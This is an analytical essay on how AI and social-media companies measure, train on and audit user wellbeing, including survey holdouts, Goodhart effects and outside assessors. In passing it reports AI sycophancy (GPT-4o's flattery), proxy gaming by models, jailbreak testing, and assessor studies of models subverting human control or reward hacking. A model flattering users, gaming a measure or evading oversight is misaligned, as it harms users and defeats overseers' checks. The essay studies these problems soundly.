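In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury, which asked people to stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. This account comes from a filing by American school districts suing the company, as described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The internal documents behind the filing were not public at the time.

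The districts allege that Meta buried the finding because it was unwelcome. According to the filing, Meta privately attributed the result to negative media coverage of the company, but one of its researchers insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to what tobacco companies had done.

Meta says the study was flawed because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Project Mercury, a pilot for a larger study, was designed to test whether researchers could overcome these expectation effects. He said that they could not, and that Meta therefore stopped.

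Stone's explanation is methodologically plausible. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and their expectations can affect the results. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants had the same problem. Expectation effects call for caution about the result, but they don't justify ending the research. Meta could have compared people who expected a benefit with people who didn't, or studied outcomes that depend less on expectations, such as how often people met their friends.

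Other research suggests the finding was at least in the right direction. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, reports two large randomized experiments from the weeks before the 2020 American election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved 0.06 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who gave it up for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. Participants in these experiments also knew what they had given up, so the results don't fully answer Stone's objection.

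Meta cooperated in those experiments, so it did not stop all research on the question. Both sides agree that it ended Project Mercury, but they dispute why. The claim that Meta stopped measuring because it disliked the results remains an inference, though the staff comments in the filing give it some support.

Companies have a reason to avoid such studies, because the results can later become evidence against them. In August 2026, a senior data analyst at Meta told a jury in Tennessee that the company shouldn't publish its user research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He had seen how others could misinterpret and misrepresent it during a famous leak. Keeping results internal is different from not collecting them, but outsiders then can't tell whether a company has ended a study for good reasons.

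### When the measure becomes a target

OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations comes close to the fourth response. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models. It had written detailed guides to good and bad model responses, and it used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. One guide distinguishes healthy engagement from attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

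OpenAI reported results from three sources. The table shows the percentage reduction in the rate of responses that fell short. The figures for the automated tests are calculated from its published pass rates.

| Type of conversation | Automated tests | Live conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
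| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

Clinicians found an improvement in every category, so the training evidently did some good. But the improvement they found was smaller than the one the automated tests measured, especially for emotional reliance. Score inflation could explain the gap, because a model trained with a guide may learn to satisfy a grader that uses the same guide. The gap could also arise because the clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5, and because the clinicians judged different conversations. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which would make any real improvement look smaller.

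OpenAI was stricter when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). Half of the test prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. Its description of the teen tests doesn't mention a similar separation between training and testing.

Facebook went further and used a proxy for wellbeing to rank its feed. In January 2018 it announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research finding that contact with friends is better for people than passive viewing. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the results in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. The company gave posts one point for a like, five for a simple reshare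 and 30 for a substantial comment. Its researchers later found that this rewarded outrage, because posts that make people angry attract many comments and reshares.

This is causal Goodhart on a very large scale. Conversations between friends may be good for people and also produce comments, but getting people to comment more doesn't make them better friends. Facebook made the change partly for wellbeing and partly because it was worried about a decline in comments and posts. When staff proposed a broader fix in 2020, Zuckerberg was reluctant to accept it if it would noticeably lower the interaction score, according to an internal memo.

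In both cases, the target was a measure of behavior. There is no documented case of a company training on a survey of users' wellbeing after the survey returned bad results. The closest example is a plan OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, shortly after the GPT-4o rollback, to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Satisfaction with ChatGPT differs from satisfaction with life, and OpenAI did not explain how it would measure either. The idea that companies would turn a wellbeing survey into a target is therefore an inference from how they have treated other measures. By contrast, there is direct evidence that companies overrule warnings and weaken remedies, from OpenAI's own admission, internal documents and sworn testimony.

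### Cases in which wellbeing prevailed

These cases can show how companies come to choose growth over wellbeing, but not how often they do, because the cases are not a random sample. They became public because someone leaked a document, filed a lawsuit or talked to a reporter, and people seldom do that when a company drops a harmful feature. Suppose companies choose wellbeing in 70 of 100 conflicts, and the public hears about 2% of those cases and 20% of the other 30. The public would then know of one or two decisions for wellbeing and about six for growth, and would wrongly conclude that companies nearly always choose growth. Companies also publicize some of their better decisions, which biases the public record towards wellbeing.

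In the most prominent recent win for user wellbeing, OpenAI didn't launch a feature that would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company's age-detection system also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given around 12 million minors access.

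OpenAI twice delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

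The advisers' concerns were about wellbeing, and the outcome was what they wanted. But they relied on their judgment rather than a survey, and they had investors on their side. OpenAI also closed its video app Sora the same week, so the decision was part of a wider retreat from side projects. The most persuasive number in the dispute may have been the age-detection system's error rate, which measured a technical failure rather than anyone's wellbeing.

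In an older example, Facebook accepted a measurable loss. In early 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. He justified this with the same research on passive viewing that he cited for the new feed. Facebook therefore put evidence about wellbeing ahead of time spent, at least for a while. However, the evidence came from general studies of social media, not from a survey testing Facebook's own change. Zuckerberg also told investors that the business would be stronger in the long run, so he was not asking them to accept a permanent loss.

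## Proposals for training on wellbeing data and for keeping some of it separate

A developer that keeps its wellbeing survey out of training still trains the assistant in large part on user approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval is the wrong target when people ask an assistant about their relationships, habits or hard decisions. They want developers to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing, and to let users decide whether to turn it on.

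### The case for training on wellbeing

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer, and most people would like it. If the assistant repeats it every few days for two months, the user may put off looking honestly at the relationship, but no rating of a single answer will have counted against the assistant.

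Developers can see within seconds that a user approves of a response, but they may not learn for weeks, or ever, that the user regrets it. Anderson and colleagues expect training to follow whichever signal is more plentiful, so they think an assistant will drift toward pleasing people unless its developer builds a signal from later outcomes. They also doubt that product features, such as a setting for blunter advice, can fix this on their own. If training keeps rewarding agreement, the feature will conflict with what the model has learned, and later updates may weaken its effect.

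This argument is strong against training on approval alone, but weaker against a developer that also trains on experts' standards for good responses, because those standards can reward candor without a survey. The signal proposed by Anderson and colleagues that is least expensive to collect is close to such a standard. It scores each response on behavior that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers would still have to show that these behaviors lead to better lives.

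A more expensive signal comes from a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how it will turn out for the user. Suppose the outcome y is 1 if the user reports no regret a month later and 0 otherwise. V₀ is the prediction at the start, and V₁ to Vₙ are the predictions after each of n turns. The developer can reward each turn by the change in the prediction, then correct the total when the user's answer arrives:

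total reward = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) + (y − Vₙ) = y − V₀

Every prediction after the first cancels out. If the predictions are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the total is +0.5 for a user with no regret and −0.5 for a user with regret, no matter how wrong the 0.8 was. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which behavior gets the most reward. The assistant therefore gets feedback at every turn without a new target to exploit.

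But the correction depends on the user's answer, and only 28% of Anthropic's respondents answered its second survey. If the developer leaves out the correction when the user doesn't answer, the total in the example is +0.3 whether or not the user has regrets. The assistant then learns to raise the prediction, which brings back all the problems of a reward model.

The most resource-intensive signal compares whole conversations and favors those that ended in less regret or more clarity. The developer doesn't have to guess which turn helped, but needs to know the later outcome of every conversation.

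Anderson and colleagues suggest sending follow-up questions, days or weeks later, to users who agree to receive them. Developers would first use the answers only for evaluation, then train on them once researchers had validated them. Validating the answers first is sensible, but Meta's model for predicting heart reactions had also passed a validation test before training with it led a chatbot to say needless goodbyes. Once a developer trains on the answers, it also can't use them as an independent check. Anderson and colleagues want developers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update, but they don't propose keeping any measure out of training for that purpose.

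Their replies to critics are mostly good. They answer the objection that wellbeing is too hard to measure and too private by arguing that developers already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. In response to the worry that a pushy assistant would impose its values, they say users would choose the mode, see a short reason for any pushback and be able to overrule it.

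If the mode is optional, people who ask for a challenging coach probably differ from people who don't, so a developer couldn't measure the mode's effect by comparing the two groups. The developer could instead invite volunteers and give the mode to a random half of them first. That trial would still miss many of the users most at risk from flattery, who may be the least likely to give it up.

### A public ranking

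*AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by amandango, proposes putting outside pressure on companies through a public website that ranks AI products by user ratings. After each conversation, people would rate how it had affected them, and companies would compete to improve their ratings. The ratings cover people's feelings, their psychological needs (for instance, whether they feel more able to make their own choices) and whether they got what they wanted from the conversation. The proposal includes several ratings so that each can make up for the weaknesses of the others.

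amandango writes that tracking people for years would be ideal, but that ratings after each conversation are much easier to collect. These ratings are too poor a substitute, because Kirk and colleagues found that warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation without detectably improving their emotional health. Collecting several ratings in the same minute wouldn't fix this. If three ratings have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 7%. A public ranking would also tempt companies to submit many versions and publish the best, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

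One advantage of the proposal over a company's own survey is that no company could hide the results. A ranking based on random samples of users, surveyed three months later, would keep that advantage and measure something closer to wellbeing.

### Acting on bad results

A developer that knows its assistant makes people lonelier, but keeps that finding out of the training reward, might appear to care more about clean data than about its users. Anderson and colleagues similarly complain that companies treat AI's effects on society, at best, as something to audit afterward.

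But a developer that holds a survey out of training can still act on the results by withdrawing the version, changing the product or training on other data. Many large drug trials use a similar separation. An independent committee sees the results for each treatment while the doctors who run the trial don't, and it can recommend stopping if patients are coming to harm. The committee can protect patients without the results influencing how doctors assess them.

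Other remedies may be slower than training on the survey, and even a rare harm could leave more than a million ChatGPT users worse off while OpenAI searched for a cause. Usually the developer can bring back the previous version within days, but that wouldn't fix a harm that every available version shares, such as the flattery that remained in ChatGPT after OpenAI's rollback. If the harm is serious and nothing else works, the developer could reasonably train on the survey and give it up as an audit metric. The developer would need a replacement metric that had already run alongside the old survey for at least one round, or nobody could tell whether the training had worked.

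### Training on some wellbeing data and auditing with the rest

Most developers can use wellbeing data for both training and auditing, because they can collect more than one kind. How well the audit works then depends on how the audit data differ from the training data.

Using different people for training and auditing gives the least protection, because any effect of the assistant's style on how people answer will appear in both groups. Using different delays gives more. A developer might train on answers collected one week after a conversation and audit with answers collected six months after. This would expose a benefit that fades, but the developer may have replaced that version of the assistant by then, and the audit would still miss a lasting change in how people answer.

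Using a different instrument for the audit gives the most protection but costs the most. The developer could train on a loneliness questionnaire and pay interviewers to ask other users whom they had seen in the past week. It could also vary the instrument, the users and the timing together, by training on questionnaires that one group answers after a week and auditing with interviews of another group after six months.

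Even then, the two measures can share errors. Suppose training improves questionnaire scores by 0.30 standard deviations, of which a third is real, a third comes from users describing their social lives more positively in any format, and a third is specific to the questionnaire. The interviews will show an improvement of 0.20. The developer can conclude from the gap that at least 0.10 of the questionnaire gain was inflated, but it can't tell that half of the remaining 0.20 is inflated too. Evidence that doesn't depend on users' descriptions, like the tax records that the Office for National Statistics used to check England's therapy program, can improve the estimate.

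### A repair, step by step

An audit metric is useful only if a developer can fix the problems it reveals, and each fix lets some information from the audit into the model. Suppose an outside custodian runs the survey and finds that a new version makes users lonelier by 0.08 standard deviations.

1. The custodian tells the team that the version failed. A bare failure reveals little. If the team also sees scores by age, country and topic, it may start adjusting the assistant for whichever group did worst, which could be a matter of chance.
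2. Staff look for a cause. They read transcripts, interview users and notice that the assistant answers most goodbyes with a new question. The transcripts should come from people outside the survey, so that staff don't fit the assistant to its respondents.
3. Staff change the training. They write examples in which the assistant lets people leave, and train on those. The survey has now influenced the model, as it should, but only through an explanation that other people can examine and test.
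4. The custodian repeats the audit with new respondents. If the team submits five possible repairs and releases the one with the best score, it is using the survey for selection.

A harmful version can also pass by chance in the last step. With 800 users in each group, the standard error of the measured effect is 0.05. Suppose versions pass if their measured harm is below 0.05, and one version's true harm is exactly 0.05. It has an even chance of passing each audit. If it fails once and then goes through three repairs that change nothing, with an audit after each, it still has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once. To guard against this, the custodian can compare the failed, repaired and old versions in one randomized trial and require the repaired version to beat the failed one. This takes 50% more users because the trial has three groups instead of two.

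Over many cycles, the team will also learn which repairs pass. Suppose that of every ten repairs, four improve users' lives, three only change how users answer the survey, and three do nothing. The first seven would pass even if the survey had no sampling error, so 43% of the repairs that pass would have changed only the survey answers. Staff would reasonably treat all seven as successes and try more like them. To catch this, the custodian needs another measure that the team never sees, which it could use every year or two on a small sample.

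### What the safeguards prevent and cost

| Safeguard | Corruption it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside custody | Staff choosing who answers, or burying the results | Slow work, and more people handling private data |
| Few, coarse reports | Tuning the assistant to small changes in the score | Staff learn of harm late and can't see who suffers it |
| Fresh questions and respondents | Fitting the assistant to known questions or people | Scores are harder to compare across years |
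| Thresholds set in advance | Explaining away a bad result | The rules may not cover an unexpected harm |
| No bonuses tied to the score | Manipulation for pay | Staff may answer only for growth |

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is a precedent for having an outside group withhold test data from an AI developer. OpenAI commissioned it from the research group Epoch AI and owns its original 300 problems. OpenAI has the solutions to most of them, but Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 50. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, outsiders would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained on the 250.

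The arrangement also had weaknesses. Epoch AI admitted in January 2025 that it should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems more about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. A wellbeing custodian should publish its contract before it collects any data. The holdout is also small. For a model that solves about half the problems, comparing its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 would reliably reveal only a gap of 22 percentage points or more.

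A survey custodian has a harder job than Epoch AI because people's answers depend on how the assistant treats them. If the developer knew who would be surveyed, it could give those people a better version of the assistant. To prevent this, the developer could assign each version to several hundred thousand users, and the custodian could secretly pick 6,300 from each group to survey.

Privacy makes such work slow, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. An Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude, and its early results show that users were more positive when Claude was warmer. Anthropic could review the groups' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its usage policies. The researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company.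 They saw only Claude's summaries of the conversations, which protected users but made Claude's mistakes hard to catch. The pilot took a lot of time and staff, and Anthropic is still working out whether it can expand the program. A survey would avoid some of these problems because respondents could agree to share their answers with the custodian.

A custodian could limit how much its reports reveal by stating only, twice a year, whether users were better off, worse off or not clearly different. Ten such reports over five years would convey at most 16 bits of information, far less than one weekly chart of scores for twenty groups. The custodian should be free to report outside this schedule if it finds severe harm.

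Fresh questions help only if they differ enough from the old ones. Texas wrote a new school test every year but kept the same style, and scores were still inflated. The PROMIS project, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested large sets of questions about depression, isolation and other problems, and placed them on common scales so that people can answer different questions and still receive comparable scores. PROMIS questions are public, so a custodian would have to write a private set and test it on many people before the first audit.

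Setting thresholds in advance takes almost no effort, but the wording matters a great deal, because a promise to block "significant" harm means very little if the trial is small. Suppose a developer considers a harm of 0.05 standard deviations unacceptable and tests each version on 800 users, with 800 others for comparison. It could block any version that is significantly worse than the old one. A version that does exactly 0.05 of harm would then pass 83% of the time, because the trial is too small to detect the harm reliably. Or the developer could release a version only if the 95% confidence interval excludes a harm that large. The harmful version would then pass only 2.5% of the time, but a completely harmless version would pass only 17% of the time. Raising that 17% to 80% would take about 6,300 users per group.

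Keeping the score out of bonuses removes the main reason to manipulate it, but managers would still face pressure from other targets, such as the core metrics that kept Instagram from switching on its break reminder by default. A company could instead judge managers on whether they ran the audit as planned and acted on its results. That would give them a reason to take the audit seriously without making them want a particular score.

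### Grants and published tests

Current practice falls far short of these safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic offered $5 million in grants for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. Each grant is typically between $500,000 and $1.5 million, according to ICTworks, so the money will pay for three to ten teams. The teams publish evaluations that any developer can use.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives applicants detailed and mostly sensible advice. Evaluations should penalize needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and researchers should compare an AI grader's verdicts with those of human experts. They should also consider using a grader that isn't one of the models being tested, which ImpactBench did not do. It also warns against tests that can be gamed with superficial changes and tests that nearly every model passes.

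The guidance asks researchers to release enough material, such as code and data, for others to reproduce their results. Outsiders can then find mistakes, but developers can also train on the published test cases, either on purpose or because the cases end up in the text that models learn from. The guidance tells researchers to avoid such contamination but doesn't ask them to keep any cases private.

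A grantee could publish the method and half of the cases, and leave the other half with a custodian. Anthropic suggests at least 100 cases for tests that use long conversations. If a model passes about half of them, comparing 50 public cases with 50 private ones would reliably detect only gaps of 28 percentage points or more. With the 1,000 cases Anthropic suggests for simpler tests, the comparison would detect gaps of 9 points or more. Researchers who want to detect training on their tests would need more cases than the guidance recommends for long conversations.

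Even private cases would test only the assistant's behavior. Some of OpenAI's grants come closer to studying users' lives. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent studies, and the company received more than 1,000 applications. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed another $5 million to research on how AI affects the lives of people aged 13 to 17.

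Anthropic also studies its own users and integrates the findings into "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements", according to its societal impacts team's web page. In an April post on X, Anthropic (2026) described one piece of research as part of "a loop we're working to close between societal impacts and model training". This is not objectionable by itself, since a company that finds a problem should change its model. But neither statement distinguishes between using a survey to find a problem and training on the answers.

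Anthropic probably doesn't currently train on its survey. It says it trains Claude for sensitive conversations on people's preferences about Claude's responses and on data that reflect the company's idea of Claude's character. If so, the survey counts as held-out under the loose definition, but nothing commits the company to keeping it that way. No major developer appears to have publicly pledged to keep wellbeing surveys out of training. OpenAI's promise to let concerns about behavior block a launch doesn't cover what goes into the reward.

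### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies began giving outside assessors access to their internal systems. Such assessors could one day take charge of a wellbeing audit.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's criteria for evaluators' independence include holding no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

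The consulting firm Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will test models, safeguards and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this, although it believes pooled or government funding would be better.

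In its first large report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. The right to disclose redactions would matter a lot in a wellbeing audit, because readers would at least know that something was missing. A company would also have a weaker case for redacting wellbeing results, since a loneliness score is unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

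OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four initial assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Their first work covers "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The team described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. According to a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently.

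Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

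None of these published descriptions includes user wellbeing. Transluce comes closest, since an assistant that manipulates people may harm them, but its pilot covers only how models behave.

The same terms would also work badly for a wellbeing audit. Six weeks is too short for a survey that follows people for three months, and four months would allow only one round. A version awaiting launch is an internal model, so under Transluce's terms the public could not learn that it had failed an audit until OpenAI released it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects users when the problem is a security flaw, but if a product makes people lonelier, they would keep using it without knowing about the harm.

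In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Assessors with this access might have missed the best warning about GPT-4o's flattery, which staff had discussed on Slack. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

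### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require AI developers to survey their users' wellbeing or to keep such surveys out of training. The EU's Digital Services Act has a somewhat similar requirement for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess every year whether their services have serious negative effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing, and pay for an independent audit of whether they comply. The law leaves them considerable freedom in how to measure those effects.

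California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could fall because fewer users were in danger or because the chatbot had become worse at detecting them. The law doesn't require a second measure that would distinguish between these causes.
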